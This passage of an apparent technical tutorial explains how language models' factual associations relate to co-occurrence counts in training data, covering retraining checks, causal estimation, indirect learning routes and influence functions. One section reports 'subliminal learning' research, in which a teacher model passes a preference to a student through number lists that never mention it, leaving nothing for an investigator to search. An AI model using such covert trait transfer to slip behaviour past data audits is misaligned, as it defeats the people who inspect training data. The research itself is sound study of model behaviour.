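The counts were rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information and 40% contained none. Errors of this kind usually make a correlation look weaker than it is if they are random, but they could distort the correlation in other ways if irrelevant matches are more common for famous names.

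Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether models do better simply because one of the names is common. Accuracy did correlate with counts of the question's entity alone and of the answer's entity alone, but these correlations disappeared among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. This supports co-occurrence as the better predictor, although accuracy on such questions is low anyway, which leaves little variation to explain.

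Second, questions about rare facts might be harder. Kandpal and colleagues looked at human answers and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest documents. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their results show that the questions were not harder to read, but the facts could still be harder to learn.

#### The retraining check

To test the causal claim, Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of filtered web pages. They picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both the entity in one of these questions and the entity in its answer, and trained a second model on the remaining documents.

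The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents. The two models differed little on questions with few documents, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation, since the researchers chose which documents to remove.

However, the experiment did not separate the effect of deleting relevant documents from the effect of training on less text. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would affect those questions too. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30% of the corpus, would have shown how much of the fall came from having less text. Since the overall decline was slight, it is unlikely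 to explain the whole fall on frequent questions.

Because the experiment also deleted all the documents for hundreds of questions at once, it shows their combined effect but almost nothing about the effect of any single document. The study excluded questions for which the program found no documents, treating these as probable linking errors, so it can't show whether a model can learn a fact from text that never mentions both entities together.

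### Estimating a causal effect without retraining

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate causal effects from existing models and corpora. They studied 32 models from the BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families, which fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing it. They asked, among other things, whether a model tends to fill in the object that appears most often with the subject, whatever the rest of the sentence means.

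Their method relies on the backdoor adjustment, a formula from the theory of causal inference:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z

X is whether an object is the one that appears with the subject most often in the corpus, and Y is whether the model gives that object as its answer. The notation "do(X)" means setting X by intervention, as in an experiment, instead of just observing it. Z stands for the confounders, which here is the number of sentences that contain both subject and object, sorted into five ranges.

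The formula compares pairs within each range and then averages the results according to the size of the range. The following invented example has 1,300 pairs and only two ranges:

| Sentences with both | Pairs | Model gives the most frequent companion | Model gives another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 1,040 | 20% of 50 pairs | 10% of 990 pairs |
| More than 100 | 260 | 60% of 150 pairs | 40% of 110 pairs |

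Without adjustment, the model gives the most frequent companion in 50% of cases and other objects in 13%, a difference of 37 percentage points. But most of the frequent companions are in the second row, where the model is more likely to give any object. Weighting each row by its share of all pairs (80% for the first and 20% for the second) gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28% for the most frequent companions and 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% for other objects, an estimated effect of 12 percentage points.

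Elazar and colleagues also paired the object that appears most often with each subject with the next most frequent object of the same type. The browser Safari, for example, appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. To separate co-occurrence from knowledge, they wrote 194 sentence patterns that keep the type of answer but change the relation, such as "was sold to" in place of "is a product of". A model that relied only on the co-occurrence of Safari and Apple would complete both patterns with "Apple".

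For BERT-base, the estimated effect of being the most frequent companion was 18.5 percentage points. The effect averaged 17.8 points across 25 versions of the model that differed only in their random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6. It was close to zero for a model with random weights and for a hypothetical model that always gave the correct answer. Having seen the exact sentence in training had a much smaller effect, about 3 points for BERT-base.

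The effect varied widely around the average, from about 58 points for capitals and for manufacturers to 2 points for places of birth and almost zero for occupations. An estimate for one kind of fact therefore can't be applied to another, so countries and foods would need their own estimate.

#### What the estimate assumes

The result is causal only if the assumptions behind it are true. Elazar and colleagues based their adjustment on a diagram they drew of which variables affect which others. They also had to assume that they had observed every variable that affects both X and Y. They acknowledge that they can't test this assumption with the data, and they leave it to future work to calculate how strong a hidden variable's effect would have to be to change the result.

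An object's own frequency may be a confounder. A common name is more likely to be the one that appears most often with a subject, and a model may also be more likely to produce it because it is common. The formula adjusts for how often the subject and object appear together, but not for how often the object appears by itself. If this matters, the 18.5 points include some effect of the object's own frequency.

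The three BERT-like families also differed from each other. In a RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained on the same text as BERT, the most frequent companion had an effect of only 5.8 points, while the object that most often appeared with the sentence pattern had an effect of 16.6 points. The figures for BERT may not hold for current chat models.

### Learning the words without the relation

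The altered patterns showed a basic limitation of co-occurrence. For example, one model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in their models trained on invented capitals.

They explain that a model can learn which words go together more quickly than it can learn what a sentence means. To predict "Copperton" after "Andoria" and "capital", the model only needs to learn that the words go together, and this is enough to minimize the training error. After that, nothing in training pushes the model to learn what the sentence means.

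Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing part of what a model had learned. They trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 on plain statements, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their earlier values, and trained it on the same statements again. Its accuracy on questions that required two facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lower third of the layers from the start gave 40.5%, so the improvement depended on the reset. Using a larger model without the reset didn't help. The 70-billion-parameter version, which they trained with a method that adjusts fewer parameters, scored 35.0%.

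A model's answers can correlate strongly with co-occurrence counts even if the model has learned little about the relation between the two concepts. An investigator who finds that these counts predict a model's link between Brazil and coffee still has to test whether the model can tell exporting coffee from importing it.

### Thresholds and very frequent names

Counts can also predict how a model represents a relation internally. As a model processes text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, or vector. For some relations, a single linear formula converts the vector for the subject into the one from which the model predicts the object:

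object vector ≈ W × subject vector + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject in the relation. Merullo and colleagues tested 24 factual relations, including which instrument a musician plays. To check whether the formula describes what the model does, they used it to edit the vector for Miles Davis and looked at whether the model's answer for his instrument changed from trumpet to guitar.

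The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects in a relation co-occurred. The correlation was 0.66 for the subjects' own frequency and 0.59 for the objects'. The average success rate exceeded 90% once the pairs in a relation co-occurred often enough:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
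| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

This held for the OLMo models at both early and late checkpoints. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish that smaller models generally need more.

The thresholds are averages for whole relations, so they don't mean that Brazil and coffee must co-occur 1,998 times before OLMo-7B links them. A model can also answer correctly below these thresholds. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average.

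More mentions of a name don't always help a model recognize it. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, gave models passages in Arabic and English and asked them to pick out the name of a place, person, food or drink. Their test set has 58,086 names associated with Arab or Western culture. The models generally did best on names that occurred between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. Accuracy fell for names that occurred more than a million times, and it fell more steeply in Arabic.

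Many of these very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube*, the name of a dish, also means "flipped", so a count of the word includes many sentences that aren't about food. The models did worse on frequent Arab place names that have other meanings than on those that don't. The decline is therefore partly due to string counts overstating how often the concept appears, as they do for "Java" in English.

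Naous and Xu took their counts from the web corpus mC4 because the models' own training data were not public. Their task also tests whether a model can recognise a name in a passage rather than produce it from memory. The result is still a good reason to plot the data before calculating a correlation. If accuracy rises and then falls as frequency increases, a single coefficient can be close to zero even though frequency has a large effect.

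### Counts from a different corpus

Counts from a substitute corpus often predict a model's behaviour about as well as counts from its own training data. When Michaelov and colleagues repeated their regressions using OpenWebText counts for models trained on the Pile, and Pile counts for models trained on OpenWebText, the fit changed little.

A fact that is common in one corpus of English text is usually common in others. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each trivia question in five corpora, and the counts from any two corpora had a rank correlation between 0.87 and 0.97.

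An open corpus may give a reasonable estimate of how often a closed model's training data mention a fact, which is useful to anyone studying such a model. But if counts from a corpus the model never saw predict its associations just as well as counts from its training data, a high correlation can't show that the model learned them from a particular corpus. A more informative test would compare models trained on two different corpora, using pairs that are common in one corpus and rare in the other.

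### The current year in OLMo 2

The two stages of OLMo 2's pretraining allow a comparison of this kind because they use different text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied how the models link years with verb tenses. They gave each model prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They took the model's implied current year to be the first year for which the past tense became less likely than the present and future.

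They then calculated the same year from two sets of counts. For the first, they counted how often each verb directly followed the exact phrase "In [year] there". For the second, they counted how often a year and a verb appeared in the same sentence, after splitting sentences of more than 20 words.

| Source of the implied year | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
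| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact phrase counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Sentence counts | 2017 | 2023 |

Both models and both sets of counts moved to a later year in the second stage. In the first stage, the exact phrase counts were closer to the models than the sentence counts were, because the sentence counts implied a year four or five years too early. The models' whole distributions also matched the counts better than a baseline that used each tense's overall frequency and ignored the year. For the exact phrase, the models' error (cross-entropy) was at most 0.36 and was 0.12 to 0.40 lower than the baseline's.

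The shift makes it less likely that the models and the counts agree only because all corpora are alike. It doesn't isolate the cause, because the second stage changed much more than the mentions of years. The counts also came from a sample of each stage, and the second set covers only the second stage, while a model at the end of that stage has learned from both.

Counts were much worse at predicting the answers when Van Adrichem and colleagues prompted the models to state the current year directly, for example with a story that begins "The year is". In the training data, the year that most often followed the word "In" was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. The 1-billion-parameter model gave 2015 on average after the first stage and 2011 after the second, and its answers after the second stage varied widely between prompts. The larger model gave 2016 after both stages.

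After supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, both models answered every prompt with 2023, which was also the most frequent year in their fine-tuning data. But the year implied by their verb tenses had already settled during pretraining, and attempts to change either year usually left the other almost unchanged. For this association, an investigator would have to search the pretraining data to explain the verb tenses and the fine-tuning data to explain the stated year.

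## Associations that form without the two words appearing together

A model can link a country with a product even if no passage in its training data mentions both. Their co-occurrence count is then zero, and a search for passages with both names finds nothing to read. Such a link can form in several ways:

- **Similar contexts.** Suppose a corpus mentions tea in passages about Burundi but never coffee. "Tea" and "coffee" often follow the same words, such as "grow", "export" and "cup of", so a model that has learned to expect "tea" after "Burundi" may come to expect "coffee" as well.
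- **A third concept.** Some passages say that the Bolaven Plateau is in Laos, and others describe the plateau's coffee farms without naming the country. A model may put the two together and link Laos with coffee.
- **General answer habits.** If "coffee" is a common word after "The country's main export is", a model may complete the sentence this way for a country it has hardly read about.
- **Related facts.** A corpus may describe a country's tropical highlands, volcanic soil and small hillside farms but not its crops. A model that has read about similar countries may guess coffee.

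Both processes can contribute to the same association. OLMo-7B may associate kimonos with Korean neighbours because "kimono" and "Korean" appear in similar contexts, because both are linked to a third concept such as Asian fashion, or for both reasons.

Answer habits are the easiest to check for. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that relies on a prompt's wording is likely to give the same answer when the subject changes. If a model answers "coffee" for Laos, Norway and Mongolia alike, its association strength for Laos and coffee will be close to zero.

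### How similar contexts become an association

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out how word statistics turn into associations in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer has attention layers, which let it draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. Im and colleagues analysed a simplified version with attention layers only, and followed what training does to three sets of parameters:

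- The output matrix turns the information at each position into scores for the next word.
- The value matrices determine what information an earlier word contributes.
- The attention matrices determine how much weight each earlier word gets.

All of these start close to zero, so at first the model gives every word the same probability. Whenever "coffee" follows "grow" in the corpus, training raises the score of "coffee" after "grow" and slightly lowers the scores of all other words. Over the whole corpus, the change for word *j* after word *i* is proportional to

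bigram(i, j) = P(i) × P(j | i) − P(i) / V

Here P(i) is the share of words in the corpus that are *i*, P(j | i) is how often *j* directly follows *i*, and V is the vocabulary size. The output matrix therefore starts as a table of which words directly follow which.

The value matrices change more slowly because training can adjust them only through the output matrix, which has to grow first. At this point the model gives all earlier words about the same weight. The changes to the value matrices combine the bigram statistic with context(i, j), which measures how often *j* appears anywhere before *i* in the same sequence, minus an average for *j*.

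The attention matrices change last, and start to give more weight to the earlier words that best predict the next one. After *s* steps with learning rate η (the size of each step), the output matrix has grown roughly in proportion to sη, the value matrices to (sη)² and the attention matrices to (sη)⁴. Early in training sη is much smaller than 1, so the attention matrices have grown much less than the others.

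Multiplying the value and output matrices gives the score that an earlier word *a*, such as "Burundi", adds to a possible next word *c*, such as "coffee":

score(a, c) = sum over all words b of context(b, a) × interchangeability(b, c)

interchangeability(b, c) = sum over all words k of bigram(k, b) × bigram(k, c)

Interchangeability is high if the same words tend to come directly before *b* and *c*, and also if both are common. Because the score adds up contributions from every word *b*, "Burundi" can raise the score of "coffee" even if the two never appear together. The following figures are invented and ignore the averages that the formulas subtract:

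| Word b | Context with "Burundi" | Interchangeability with "coffee" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| drums | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| coffee | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

"Burundi" adds 0.23 to the score of "coffee", most of it through "tea".

An association can form this way regardless of whether it is true. In TinyStories, the collection of simple stories that Im and colleagues used for their tests, the words most interchangeable with "happy" included "sad", "angry" and "scared". Similarly, a model might learn to predict "cocoa" and "cotton" after "Burundi", along with "coffee", whether or not Burundi grows them.

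#### How far the result holds

The mathematical guarantee covers very little training. For a model with three layers, sequences of 200 words and a learning rate of 0.005, it covers only the first five training steps.

When Im and colleagues trained such a model on TinyStories, its weights stayed close to the predictions for much longer. The cosine similarity between the two (1 means they point in exactly the same direction) remained above 0.998 through 100 passes over the data. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. But the model hadn't learned much by then, as its average loss of 5.35 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 210 of the 3,000 words in its vocabulary.

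Larger models deviate more from the predictions. Im and colleagues also examined the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has components that the theory leaves out. Its associations between words closely matched the predicted ones early in training, then diverged from them, starting in the earlier layers. The comparison is approximate because the statistics came from OpenWebText rather than the Pile, Pythia's training corpus.

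Im and colleagues suggest that these early associations anchor later learning, but say that the associations change the model's output only slightly at first. The derivation shows that a transformer can link two words that never appear together, but not how much of a particular association in a finished model arose this way.

### Facts that models recall without a matching sentence

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) found that models could answer some factual questions even when no sentence in the corpus seemed to contain the answer. They trained eight models, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. For each of 7,731 facts, they counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the object, including under other names.

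The facts came from the test in *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024). The test turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" or "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and takes the statement with the highest probability as the model's answer. For each type of question, every option is the right answer equally often, so a model gains nothing by always favouring the same one. Wiland and colleagues also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" in a question about its manufacturer.

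Christoph and colleagues found no matching sentence for 966 of the facts, but the models still answered 14% to 19% of these correctly, according to charts in the proceedings of *The First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization (L2M2)* (2025). For facts with exactly one matching sentence, accuracy was 17% to 24%, only 1 to 5 percentage points higher, depending on the model. For facts with at least 1,024 matches, accuracy was 79% to 89%.

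Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, because the models choose from a fixed list, but guessing probably doesn't explain all of them. Early in training, the largest Mamba-2 model answered correctly for about 9% of the facts for which it had not yet seen a matching sentence. By the end, it answered correctly for about 17% of the facts that still had no matching sentence. If the model had only guessed, its accuracy would probably have stayed about the same, although the facts left at the end may differ in difficulty from the earlier ones.

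Christoph and colleagues suggest that the search missed some passages and that the models also learned from related facts or made educated guesses. Missed passages are likely, because counts by sentence leave out links that span several sentences. Educated guesses are also plausible, since a model could infer a Japanese birthplace from the surname Nakamura, and a filter that compares spellings wouldn't remove that fact. Searching whole articles for the 966 facts and working out what the pronouns refer to would show how many have no supporting passage.

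### Learned links that depart from co-occurrence counts

Even when two words do appear together, how often they do so may become a worse guide to the strength of their link as training continues. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied this with transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts include scene notes such as "takes book from mother". Wu and colleagues gave each word two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn from the data that "book" in a note goes with "book" in speech.

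They measured how much a matching note helped a model predict the spoken word:

gain = log P(spoken "book" | note mentions a book) − average of log P(spoken "book" | note mentions something else)

This has the same form as the association strength for countries and products. They then calculated how much of the variation in gain across 100 common nouns could be explained by the number of 512-token chunks containing both forms of the word.

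In transformers, the share of the variation explained by the counts rose early in training and then fell, while the gain kept growing. The same happened in Mamba-2, a newer type of network, and in a transformer that Wu and colleagues trained with images in place of the notes. In LSTMs, an older type of network that compresses all earlier input into a fixed-size state, the counts explained a growing share of the variation, but the gain stayed small.

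Wu and colleagues conclude that transformers rely first on co-occurrence and later on richer features. Tests on the 12-layer transformer's attention heads, the units within each attention layer, give further evidence that it uses the notes. Switching off the heads that carry information from the note to the spoken word raised the average −log *p* of the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads changed it only to 4.76.

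Saturation could also explain why the counts became less informative. If a few hundred co-occurrences are enough for the model to learn a word, it may learn a word with 5,000 no better than one with 500. The experiment also doesn't show that a link can form without any co-occurrence, since both forms of each word appeared together in training.

For facts, the trend may be the opposite. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the correlation between a fact's frequency and correct recall grew stronger during pretraining. Many facts are so rare that a model still hasn't seen them nearly often enough, which may explain the difference.

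### Inferring a city from distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a hidden fact from many indirect clues. They trained GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on distances and directions between known cities and places with made-up names. "City 50337", for instance, stood for Paris, and one training example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that a close neighbour couldn't reveal it.

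A single distance narrows the location only to a large circle around Sydney, so the model had to combine several examples. Across ten training runs with five hidden cities, it named the right city 56% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues also asked the model which food people commonly eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the other options. The model gave the correct food an average probability of 57%. No training example mentioned food, so the model must have connected the made-up name to the food through what it had inferred about the place.

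The conditions were favourable, since the model saw more than 5,000 examples for each hidden city and had already learned about the real cities in pretraining. It essentially failed when given up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of being trained on them. It also did poorly on the harder task of identifying two arithmetic functions from a mixture of their outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, so current models can probably infer more. But the results varied considerably between training runs and prompts, and clues in ordinary pretraining data are mixed with much more irrelevant text.

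Such chains can fail. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on plain statements about invented capitals also did badly when a question reversed the order of a fact or used it only indirectly. The food test may have worked better than their two-fact questions partly because only the link between "City 50337" and Paris was new to the model, while the two-fact questions combined two new facts. By the same reasoning, a model is more likely to link Laos with coffee if it has already learned a lot about coffee on the Bolaven Plateau.

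### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a preference can pass between models through data that never mentions it. As described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any response that contains anything besides numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it may name cats as its favourite animal more often after this training.

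The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. If the student starts with the same parameters as the teacher, training it to reproduce those numbers can also make it favour cats. A student that starts from a different base model does not acquire the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains that the two models must start out very similar for the same preference to affect their numbers in the same way. The paper also cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data removes the effect, which suggests that the signal isn't in the meaning of the text.

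Even with a shared base model, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues studied students trained with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, set by the "rank". In Qwen 2.5, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but one for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank they tried. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1.

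The effect also depended on the system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation). One set of students, trained with Qwen's default system prompt, named wolves in 50.4% of answers when that prompt was present and in 12.9% when it was absent, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

Nief and colleagues therefore call the effect an artifact of LoRA. That claim may be too broad, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

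The teacher may pass on the concept more than the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The preference did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

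None of these experiments involved a country and a product. But developers train models on text written by other models, and an association passed on this way would leave no relevant words in the training data for an investigator to search for. The model's parameters may be more informative. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student model by checking which words the changes in its parameters made more likely.

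### What a zero count shows

A zero count means only that a search never found both names within the chosen unit of text. If the search covered all stages of training and included nicknames, pronouns and other languages, the association probably didn't come from passages that state it directly, but it could still have come from the training data indirectly.

The investigator can look for signs of each route. For Laos and coffee, searching the training data for "coffee" together with the names of Laotian regions and towns might reveal a third concept that links the two. If the model also associates Laos with cocoa and cotton, similar contexts become a more likely explanation. Asking the model about other countries with similar highlands would help show whether it is guessing from related facts. These checks can make one explanation more plausible than another, but confirming it still requires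 a retraining test.

Indirect routes also matter when the two words often appear together. Even if a corpus has a million passages that mention both Brazil and coffee, those passages may account for only part of the model's association between them.

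## Scoring training passages by their influence on the model

Counts and searches treat every passage that mentions both Brazil and coffee the same way, and they miss passages that strengthen the link without containing both words. An influence function scores each training passage by estimating how much the model's output would change if developers retrained the model without that passage. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to study how single observations affect a result, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017.

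### Deriving the score

Suppose training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss over *n* passages. At that point the passages' gradients cancel out. A passage's gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss on that passage rises as the parameter increases. Removing a passage *z* upsets the balance, and the parameters have to move to a new minimum. The influence function estimates the effect of this move from three quantities:

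- **The gradient of the passage**, ∇L(z). Removing the passage leaves an imbalance of ∇L(z)/n in the average gradient.
- **The inverse curvature**, H⁻¹. The curvature matrix H, also called the Hessian, describes how quickly the average gradient changes as the parameters move. Where the loss curves steeply, a small move restores the balance, and where it is nearly flat, the parameters have to move further. The estimated move is H⁻¹∇L(z)/n.
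- **The gradient of the query**, ∇L(q). The query is the test sentence, and its gradient converts the move into a change in the model's loss on that sentence.

Multiplying them gives the score:

score(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Because the loss is −log P, removing the passage changes log P(q) by about −score/n. A positive score means the passage supports the output. Adding a second copy has the opposite effect. Some papers reverse the sign, which matters when comparing results.

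### A worked example with 100 passages

For example, a tiny model might have only three parameters, one score each for "coffee", "football" and "sugar" as the word after "Brazil". It converts these scores into probabilities. Its training corpus has 100 passages, of which 60 continue with "coffee", 30 with "football" and 10 with "sugar", so after training it gives these words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

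The gradient of a passage is the model's three probabilities, minus 1 for the word that actually follows:

| Passage | coffee | football | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with coffee | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Continues with football | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Continues with sugar | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.9 |

The query is about coffee, so its gradient is the same as the first row. Its raw dot products with the rows are 0.26 for a coffee passage, −0.44 for a football passage and −0.24 for a sugar passage. Removing a football passage must raise the probability of coffee by the same amount as removing a sugar passage, because coffee would follow in 60 of the remaining 99 passages in both cases. But the raw products suggest that removing the football passage would raise it almost twice as much.

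The curvature term corrects this. For this model, H is

| | coffee | football | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| football | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| sugar | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the query gradient by the inverse of H means finding three numbers that H turns into (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). One solution is (−1/0.6, 0, 0), or about (−1.67, 0, 0). Its dot product with a coffee passage's gradient is −1.67 × −0.4 = 0.67, and its dot product with the gradient of either other kind of passage is −1.67 × 0.6 = −1.

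| Passage removed | Raw product | Score | Estimated change in log P(coffee) | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.26 | 0.67 | −0.0067 | −0.0068 |
| Football | −0.44 | −1.00 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Sugar | −0.24 | −1.00 | +0.010 | +0.010 |

In this model, the estimated change is −(1/60 − 1/100) for a coffee passage and +1/100 for any other, so influence depends only on the number of coffee passages and the total number of passages. A real language model shares its parameters across contexts, so a passage about Colombian coffee, or one about "the country's harvest", can also have a score for the Brazil query.

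The estimates are less reliable for large groups of passages. Adding up the scores for 30 coffee passages predicts a change in log P(coffee) of −0.20, but the exact change is −0.34. For all 60, the sum is −0.40, which would lower the probability of coffee from 60% to 40%, but removing those passages would lower it to zero. Individual scores also shrink as the corpus grows. With 60,000 coffee passages out of 100,000, removing one would change log P(coffee) by less than a hundred-thousandth.

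### Curvature in a real network

The derivation assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that large networks break this assumption in two ways. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the loss may still curve downward in some directions. Many different sets of parameters can also give the same loss. The Brazil model has this second problem too, because adding the same number to all three of its parameters leaves the probabilities unchanged. H therefore has no inverse, although every solution to the equation above gives the same scores.

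Grosse and colleagues replace H with G + λI. The matrix G, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, approximates H by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values, which rules out negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which prevents enormous parameter changes in flat directions.

With this change, the score estimates how the finished model would change if it had to fit the passage slightly better or worse while its parameters and its outputs on other text stayed close to their present values. It no longer estimates the result of training from scratch without the passage. Grosse and colleagues expect such estimates to miss large reorganisations of a model's internal representations during training.

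### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store. Each training passage also needs its own gradient. According to Grosse and colleagues, computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much computation as pretraining, and a simple implementation would repeat this work for every query.

选择

Picking candidate passages with a word search first saves computation. Grosse and colleagues tried this with the 10,000 passages that best matched each query under a version of BM25, but such a filter discards passages that share few words with the query. They also tried processing many queries together, so that each passage's gradient was computed only once, and compressed the query gradients to fit them in memory. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, although they searched only a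 fraction of the corpus and left out the attention layers. Anthropic reports that a small share of the passages accounted for most of the influence, but that no single passage had much.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, instead compressed the passages' gradients with random projection, which turns a very long list of numbers into a much shorter one while roughly preserving the dot products between lists. They kept 65,536 numbers for each of the 365 million passages in C4, the training corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model. The resulting index takes up 87 terabytes, but it can be used for any later query without processing the corpus again.

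#### Four ways to approximate the curvature

**Gradient similarity** compares the gradients directly, like the raw products in the Brazil example, and leaves out the curvature. It takes the least computation of any method. An older version called TracIn adds up the products from several checkpoints, weighted by the size of the training steps.

**TrackStar**, Chang and colleagues' method, estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. Before compression, it divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, which the training software has already recorded. It then uses a mixture of gradients from training passages and test queries to find directions in which many gradients are large, and gives those directions less weight. Including the queries matters when they all follow a template such as "X is famous for its Y", because the shared wording would otherwise account for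 much of every score.

**K-FAC** approximates the Gauss–Newton Hessian one layer at a time. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries. At each token, the gradient of these weights is the product of the layer's inputs and an error signal at its outputs. K-FAC assumes the two are independent and estimates a matrix of 1 million entries for the inputs and one of 16 million for the error signal. It estimates the error-signal matrix from tokens sampled from the model's predictions instead of corpus tokens.

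**EK-FAC** keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, because K-FAC's independence assumption distorts the curvature estimates. In the example, this adds 4 million numbers, for a total of 21 million, which is more than five times the number of weights in the layer.

| Method | Curvature | Cost besides the passages' gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | None |
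| TrackStar | Estimated from compressed gradients | One pass over those gradients |
| K-FAC | Two matrices per layer | One pass over training text |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC with corrected amounts | A further pass and more memory |

The correction in EK-FAC may not be worth the extra computation. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that the method ranked passages almost identically with and without it (rank correlation of at least 0.97), though they checked only 16 pairs of queries for each type of sentence. This comparison doesn't measure how often any of these methods finds the right passages, which requires a test with known answers.

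#### Dividing by the length of the gradient

The gradients of a passage's tokens add up, so long passages can rank highly for unrelated queries. Chang and colleagues often saw this in their results. They correct for it with normalisation, dividing each gradient by its magnitude so that only its direction affects the score.

Normalisation can favour very short passages instead. Sindlinger and colleagues used it with K-FAC on a model trained on Wikipedia and found that 22% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for factual queries were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." In such fragments, a single name contributes most of the gradient.

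A normalised score also no longer estimates the effect of removing the passage. In the Brazil example, the normalised scores are 1 for a coffee passage, −0.80 for a football passage and −0.41 for a sugar passage, even though removing the football passage has the same effect as removing the sugar passage. The sugar passage's score is closer to zero because sugar is rare, which makes the passage's gradient larger, and the score is divided by the size of that gradient. Normalised scores can be useful for ranking passages, but their sum doesn't estimate how much a group of passages contributes.

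### Why an association needs a contrast pair

A high score for "Brazil is famous for its coffee" doesn't show that a passage links coffee with Brazil. An advertisement for a coffee machine could make the model more likely to produce "coffee" after any country's name. Scoring the whole sentence makes this worse, since passages that merely make "is famous for its" more likely would also get high scores. The investigator should therefore compute the query's gradient only for the word "coffee", given the words before it, and then subtract the scores for other countries:

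contrast(z) = score(z, coffee after Brazil) − average of score(z, coffee after another country)

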